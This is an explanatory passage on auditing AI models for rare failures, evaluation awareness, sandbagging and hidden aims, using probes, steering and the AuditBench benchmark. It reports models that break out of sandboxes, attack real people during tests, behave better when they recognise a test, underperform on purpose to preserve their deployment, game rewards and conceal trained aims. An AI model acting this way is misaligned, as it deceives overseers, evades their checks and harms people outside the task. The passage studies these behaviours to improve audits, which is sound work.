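With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63 percent, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these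 misses involved very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers warn that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

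For an auditor, the main weakness is that the method assumes future queries will resemble those in the test. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new uses for a model. The riskiest ten queries also can't reveal a failure whose trigger is absent from the sample. Forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, a thousand times further than Jones and colleagues checked. An auditor could reasonably withhold a certificate or order more tests because of a forecast, but it would be a poor basis for granting a certificate.

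Other researchers make rare failures more common in order to estimate how often they normally occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines this idea, known as importance sampling, with techniques for steering a model towards a behaviour. If steering makes a harmful reply 1,000 times more likely, the tester counts each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure. A few thousand steered replies can then give an estimate that would otherwise take millions of ordinary ones, provided the steering produces the same kinds of harm that the unmodified model would.

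The estimates still depend on what people ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how likely 12 models were to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results differed substantially between sets of prompts as well as between models. A certificate that gives a probability for a rare failure should therefore name the set of prompts used to estimate it.

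### Red-teaming and automated auditors

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team may consist of people, AI models or both, and it concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause trouble rather than sampling at random. An afternoon of red-teaming can be enough to refute a claim that a safeguard has no serious flaws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, however, that finding a failure is different from estimating how probable it is. Customers may never come across an attack that took a million automated attempts to find. If the red team finds nothing, there may still be failures where it didn't look.

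Automated auditors use one AI model to test another. Anthropic has released two, Petri and Bloom. With Petri, a tester supplies short descriptions of situations, and an auditor model acts them out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that model uses. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, generates its own scenarios and reports how often and how strongly the behaviour appears.

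Anthropic's in-house audit works in a similar way on a larger scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its method, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator model can write the system prompt, write the start of the tested model's reply, or rewind a conversation and try a different approach. The judge scores about 30 aspects of behaviour. Because each scenario is used twice, the sessions are equivalent to between 1,150 and 2,300 independent ones, depending on how similar the paired results are.

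An overall score can hide changes in opposite directions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall on this audit than Opus 5. The new model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A bank and a software company might reasonably disagree about which model was safer, so an auditor should publish a separate score for each behaviour.

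The scores also depend on the judge. When Anthropic compared several judge models with human graders for Bloom, some matched the human grades much more closely than others. If harm is rare, a judge that labels every transcript harmless will still match human grades on almost all typical transcripts, so high agreement doesn't show that the judge can detect harm. Auditors can check for this by planting transcripts of known failures among the ordinary ones and counting how many the judge catches. They should also have people grade the same transcripts independently, since experts often disagree about what counts as deception.

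Leaving transcripts out of a review can matter more than misjudging the ones included. After Anthropic learned that its models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth was in a set that the search had missed, which turned up only when staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

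A failure rate also needs a sensible denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, but in most of those runs the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

Auditors disagree about how far invented scenarios can replace samples of real use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real conversations do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Chiodo is right about measuring failure rates, but finding dangers that have not yet appeared requires scenarios that no customer has tried.

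### What a fall from 39 to 3.1 percent means

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a large improvement in how its models behave in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

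Chance could not plausibly explain Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5, even in a small test. With 100 independent scenarios, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 1 to 8 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 30 to 49 percent for Mythos 5. With 1,000 scenarios, they would narrow to about 2 to 4 percent and 36 to 42 percent. But it would take about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish the 0.2 percentage point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 from chance, so this result is not a sound basis for choosing between those two models.

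The choice of what to count has a larger effect. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often. A company could report a problem in 25 percent of similar runs or in 3 percent, depending on whether it counted every run in which the model reached outside the sandbox or only those in which it misused what it found there.

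Simple changes to how the company deploys a model, such as describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. An auditor who tests with those instructions and then certifies a product that runs without them would badly understate the risk.

The 3.1 percent figure also applies only to scenarios that tempt the model. To estimate a rate for customers, the auditor has to multiply it by how often a similar temptation occurs in real work:

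0.031 × share of tasks with such an opportunity

If 1 task in 100 offers one, the estimate is about 1 in 3,200 tasks, and the company from the start of this section would meet its limit of 1 in 1,000. If 1 task in 10 does, the estimate is about 1 in 320, and the company would fail. The sandbox test cannot show which rate is right, so the auditor would also need a sample of customers' tasks.

In another test of Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence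 interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. The two tests counted different actions under different conditions, and neither sampled ordinary use, so averaging their results, 21 and 39 percent, would not give a better estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for customers.

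## Testing models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software switched on the full emissions controls only during official tests. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, and the cars passed. Researchers then measured some of the cars on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming the engines this way on purpose.

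An AI model may also behave better in tests than in use, even if nobody at the company intended it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect tests, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use as a by-product of training, and the code won't show it. Test results may therefore mislead the developer as much as the auditor.

Training on test-like material can make a model better at recognising tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found some of its test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios it had used in training. Over the later stages of training, the share of those tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent. Training for something else can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives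 Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that researchers had trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, also became better at detecting signs of a test.

### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues measured how well models can separate tests from real use when asked, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Models and humans both did better on transcripts of agents, which contain more clues, such as folder names.

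A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so testers also count how often models raise the possibility unprompted. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research put the figure at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 10 to 15 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a rate of growth, but the increase is too large for the choice of test alone to explain.

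Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could often tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a test, even when the model's own answers to that question were little better than guesses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such an internal signal doesn't reliably predict what the model will say or do. An auditor who counts only explicit mentions may therefore underestimate how often models recognise tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this among the limitations of its own assessment and says evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

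### Whether noticing changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test but behaves as it does in ordinary use would give auditors accurate results. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, experimenters have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so good behaviour on tasks that are obviously tests of honesty may not carry over to others.

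Other experiments found the opposite effect or none. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered the rate. The models with the largest gaps also voiced wrong guesses about the purpose most often. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

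Xiong and colleagues (2025) rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that deception then fell by about 25 percent on average. Because these models behaved worse when the prompt looked like a test, an auditor can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model behave better, and has to measure the effect for the model and behaviour in question.

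Developers don't always publish measurements of how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

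Without such an estimate, an improvement between two models is hard to interpret. After Mythos 5 attacked a real developer during a test by AISI, newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

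A model's capability score can also be too high if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified a web-research benchmark and obtained the answers without doing the research. A score that includes such cases overstates the model's ability to do web research.

### How much clean runs are worth

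Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction r of the test runs. Let p be its failure rate when it sees no sign of a test. The failure rate in the audit is then only (1 − r)p. By the rule of three, n clean runs put this rate below about 3/n, so

p ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

Only the unrecognised runs count. With 3,000 clean runs:

| Share of runs recognised as tests | Runs that still count | Upper bound on failure rate |
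|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

If the model recognises 96 percent of tests, the auditor would need 75,000 clean runs to get back to a bound of 0.1 percent, and no number of runs is enough if it recognises every test.

The 2.5 percent bound is an extreme case because it assumes that recognition prevents every failure. If recognition instead cuts the failure rate to a fraction k of its usual level, the number of runs that count is

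n(1 − r + rk)

peralice's figures for Fable 5.2 give k = 7/34, or about 0.21. With 96 percent recognition, 3,000 clean runs would then be worth about 710, and the bound would be 0.42 percent. With Fable 5.1's figures they would be worth about 2,800, and the bound would hardly change. These values of k come from one task and from models that were told about the test, so they only illustrate how much depends on k. If a model behaves worse under test, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, k is above 1 and clean runs are worth more than their number.

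The calculation also treats the 96 percent as firm recognition, whereas AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it *might* be in an evaluation. A cautious model may also suspect this during real tasks. If it does so in a fraction f of them, and behaves perfectly in those cases, its overall failure rate in use is (1 − f)p. With f at 50 percent, the bound falls from 2.5 to 1.25 percent. With f at 96 percent, it returns to 0.1 percent, because the model suspects a test as often in ordinary work as in the audit. The auditor therefore needs to know how the rate of suspicion differs between tests and real use, which can't be worked out from the rate in tests alone.

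Even the extreme case could be too generous for two reasons. The model may recognise some tests silently, so that fewer than 120 runs count. The runs it fails to recognise may also be unusual, perhaps because they are short and offer little incentive to misbehave.

The discount applies only to good results. A model that misbehaves in a test has still shown that it can misbehave, and an auditor shouldn't dismiss this because the model wrote that everything was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

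### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, mainly threatens claims about the most a model can do. A model that hides its ability to carry out cyberattacks could get a certificate that requires only weak safeguards. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted to but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a later case, in which Apollo Research saw Meta's Muse Spark underperform to preserve its own deployment.

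AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well auditors could catch sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to sandbag by performing like a smaller, weaker model unless the input contained a password. The organisers used the password to confirm that the hidden ability existed, since each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one task. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to test whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

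A blue team, playing the auditors, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, which included programming, science questions and hacking puzzles. The team had the models' weights but didn't know how the red team had trained them. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the instructions and examine internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. The only model it recommended for deployment was sandbagging. It gave each of the three honest models more than a 90 percent chance of sandbagging, though the scoring rules may have encouraged it to exaggerate.

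In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now got two out of five verdicts right, identifying the sandbagger it had recommended and clearing one honest model, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in one sandbagger, and often raised suspicion of honest models |
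| Varying the instructions | Raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Looking for internal signs of deception | Correctly indicated one sandbagger, but also reacted to harmless habits |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on a different task | Worked on the model that sandbagged broadly, but not on the one that did so on a single task |
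| Training the model not to refuse | Brought out no hidden ability |

The fourth method was the most useful. The blue team ran out of time to apply it to the second sandbagger's hacking task, but when the researchers did so after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed the sandbagging.

The game may be harder or easier than a real audit. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which probably makes them harder to catch than a model that reasons about its plan in writing. But abilities locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than abilities that a model withholds on its own. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues say the game is too small to supply error rates for the methods. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

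### Making tests more like real use

An auditor can reduce test recognition by making scenarios more realistic. This can take little work for chatbots. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that adding typing errors and a plausible reason for asking greatly reduced recognition. Tests of agents need believable files, tools and records, which take much more work to create. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that surface changes will help less with larger models, which rely more on the content of a situation than on its format. The benefit also fades if developers train on the new scenarios, so auditors have reason to keep theirs private.

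Testers can avoid most of the work of inventing a scenario by using conversations from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, after removing identifying details. They kept everything up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur after release, and the researchers later checked the forecast by counting bad replies in real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

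The models suspected they were being tested about as often in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. By the calculation above, clean results from such replays need little or no discount. The replays predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories.

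The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward used in training. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Under a certification limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

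Outside auditors rarely have access to the private conversations that replays require. OpenAI therefore tried the method on five of its models using roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were weaker but still informative. Either version can cover only situations that users have already brought to a model.

After release, an auditor can compare test results with records of deployment, as researchers did when they measured Volkswagens' emissions on the road. If graders find no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks, the upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate needs no adjustment, provided the graders would have caught any failures. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and production, according to Hsu and Arnesen. Customers are exposed to the model while this evidence accumulates, so the comparison can confirm or overturn a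 certificate but can't justify issuing the first one.

### Changing the model for the test

An auditor with white-box access can also leave the test unchanged and alter the model's internal signs of recognising it. This technique, called steering, adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs. When Anthropic used steering to suppress patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as Hobbhahn explained in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This would be expected if the model had been behaving better because it recognised the tests.

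A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after steering may not have changed its belief about being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the internal pattern an experimenter changes may overlap with the one that makes the model refuse. Steering could then weaken refusals directly, whatever the model believed. Adding random patterns of the same size is a partial check. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, random patterns had no effect on a small Llama model, while steering it towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but it does not rule out an overlap with refusal.

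Steering may also fail to change the model's belief that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it took a situation for a test. A sentence saying that the situation was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero, while steering had a weaker effect. An auditor should therefore investigate if a model misbehaves under steering, but take only modest reassurance if it behaves well.

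For capability ceilings, further training is the better-supported remedy. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct answers from the test's own tasks to remove any sandbagging. The auditor can then base the ceiling on the model's score after training, without having to decide whether it was sandbagging. This is cautious because the score may overstate the model's original ability. In the auditing game, the password raised the second sandbagger's hacking score by 13 points and training raised it by about 35, so much of the gain from training may have been new skill.

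The method requires permission to train a copy of the model, and at least one correct solution to the task. If the task is dangerous, someone has to produce a working example of what the audit is meant to prevent, and keep it secure. If nobody has solved the task, there is no example to train on. The method also doesn't help with claims about conduct, such as whether an agent uses passwords that nobody gave it, because training the copy on examples of good conduct would change the behaviour being tested.

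## Inspecting a model's internals

Retraining a copy of a model can recover a withheld ability, but it can't show whether the model has a hidden aim. An auditor with the weights can look for signs of one inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another and passes it on. These intermediate results are called activations. Customers see only the model's output, but the auditor can also record the activations for any prompt, look for patterns in them, and change them to see the effect.

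### What access to the weights adds

The simplest inspection tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build a probe for false statements, an auditor runs the model on statements already known to be true or false and records the activations, h, for each. The auditor then finds weights w and a constant b for which

score = w · h + b

is positive for false statements and negative for true ones. If h were only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe would classify the statement as false. Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers.

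An auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe, and may have none of the behaviour that matters most. A probe may also fail on new kinds of example, as existing lie detectors do for some types of lie, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Auditors can look for concepts without labelled examples by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few parts:

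h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this point in the text. The list of features is very long, but nearly all the strengths are zero at any given point. The auditor reads the passages where each feature is strongest, gives the feature a label such as "flattery", and searches the labels for anything worrying. Because the sum is approximate, it may leave out what the auditor is looking for.

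A newer tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. If the second copy recovers the original activations well, the text must contain much of their information. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so an auditor should confirm any alarming description by other means.

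Reading activations shows what information is present, but the model may not use it. To check whether it does, the auditor can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the auditor can subtract the average activations for dishonest replies from those for honest replies to get a pattern v, then replace the activations h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the change. Testers use this technique, called steering, to suppress signs that a model recognises a test.

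The weights also make it easier to find prompts that cause failures. An auditor can use them to calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would raise or lower the chance of a forbidden reply. The auditor can then use the gradient to choose changes instead of guessing. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, de facto white-box access is enough for gradient-based attacks, studying activations and fine-tuning a model (training it further). An auditor needs separate permission to search the training data for documents that teach or reward a suspected aim.

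Inspection can also matter for capability ceilings. Some developers use "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity facts and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model tested only with questions could therefore appear to stay below a ceiling, even though someone with access to its weights could recover the knowledge and exceed it.

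### Four teams look for a concealed aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training instead of doing what the scoring is meant to encourage. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

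*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through its external interface did not.

This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access they need. A team with both the weights and the training data might succeed mainly by searching the data. Also, only one team had restricted access, and another team with the same restrictions might have done better. In the sandbagging game run by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, by contrast, the auditors had the weights but still misjudged most of the models.

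Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the weights or the data. The auditor formats the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal information in its replies as the assistant may reveal it when writing as a user. The auditor needs control over the prompt format, which a company's public service may not allow.

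Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents so that they could repeat the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that describes a model's activations in text. They report that agents with the tool outperformed agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. This is better evidence for inspecting internals because it separates the effect of the tool from the effect of having the training data.

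### AuditBench

A single model with one hidden aim is a narrow test of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour they made four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, combining two ways of planting the behaviour (example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

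An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time to see how much it helped. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

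| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written beginnings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
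| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's weights. Each uses a second model to write varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with invented documents and the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three to four percentage points with the stronger training, which also penalised replies that confessed. The agent succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time, across all the tools, on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. No tool beat chat alone on these models by more than 2.1 points.

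Some methods worked much better in particular cases than on average. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, but in 15 with automatically written beginnings for the model's replies.

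A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers to fit the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature in this model for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in and the agent wasted time investigating it.

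Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable agent might narrow it. A demonstration of an inspection tool alone can be misleading, so an auditing firm that buys one should measure how often its staff or agents find planted behaviours with it.

The success rates also limit what an auditor can conclude from a search that finds nothing. If the chance of a hidden behaviour starts at 50 percent and the auditor never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 30 percent with methods that find 58 percent of hidden behaviours, but only to about 44 percent with methods that find 22 percent. The calculation is the same as for a failed search for a dangerous ability.

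Real auditors do make false accusations, but AuditBench can't measure how often, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent has to make ten guesses each time.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Researchers plant behaviours in models because they need to know the right answer to score an auditor. Planting behaviours also lets them make many varied models and repeat the same test with a new tool. Without planted behaviours, an auditor who found nothing in a commercial model could not tell whether the model was clean or the method was weak.

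But planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. That comparison is less useful if the behaviour developed gradually during the main training run, because there is no clean earlier version to compare against.

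Planted behaviours could also be harder to detect than natural ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, and a commercial model with an unwanted habit may have had no such training. Success on AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it, and nobody knows which of their methods produces models most like a natural case. The 58 percent figure therefore can't serve as a detection rate for commercial models, though auditors have little reason to trust a tool elsewhere if it fails on the benchmark.

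Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody deliberately planted in a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers looked for problems using text descriptions of the model's activations. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these cases with independent methods. This shows that inspection can find real behaviour of this kind in a commercial model. Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because nobody has a complete list of what there was to find.

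### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a model an auditor should examine. One option is neurons, the small units that make up much of a network and each contribute a single number to its activations. In 2023, most neurons looked impossible to interpret because they seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

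In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

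An image model had a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which became a famous example against the idea that neurons are readable. Cammarata explains that the neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's computations takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship programme reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper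 and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it contributed the name "John".

Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, had started from the opposite premise, that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites stronger criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings.

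Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because an auditor could label every neuron correctly without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended one of their tests to 23 open models by counting how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. By this measure, an auditor has more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

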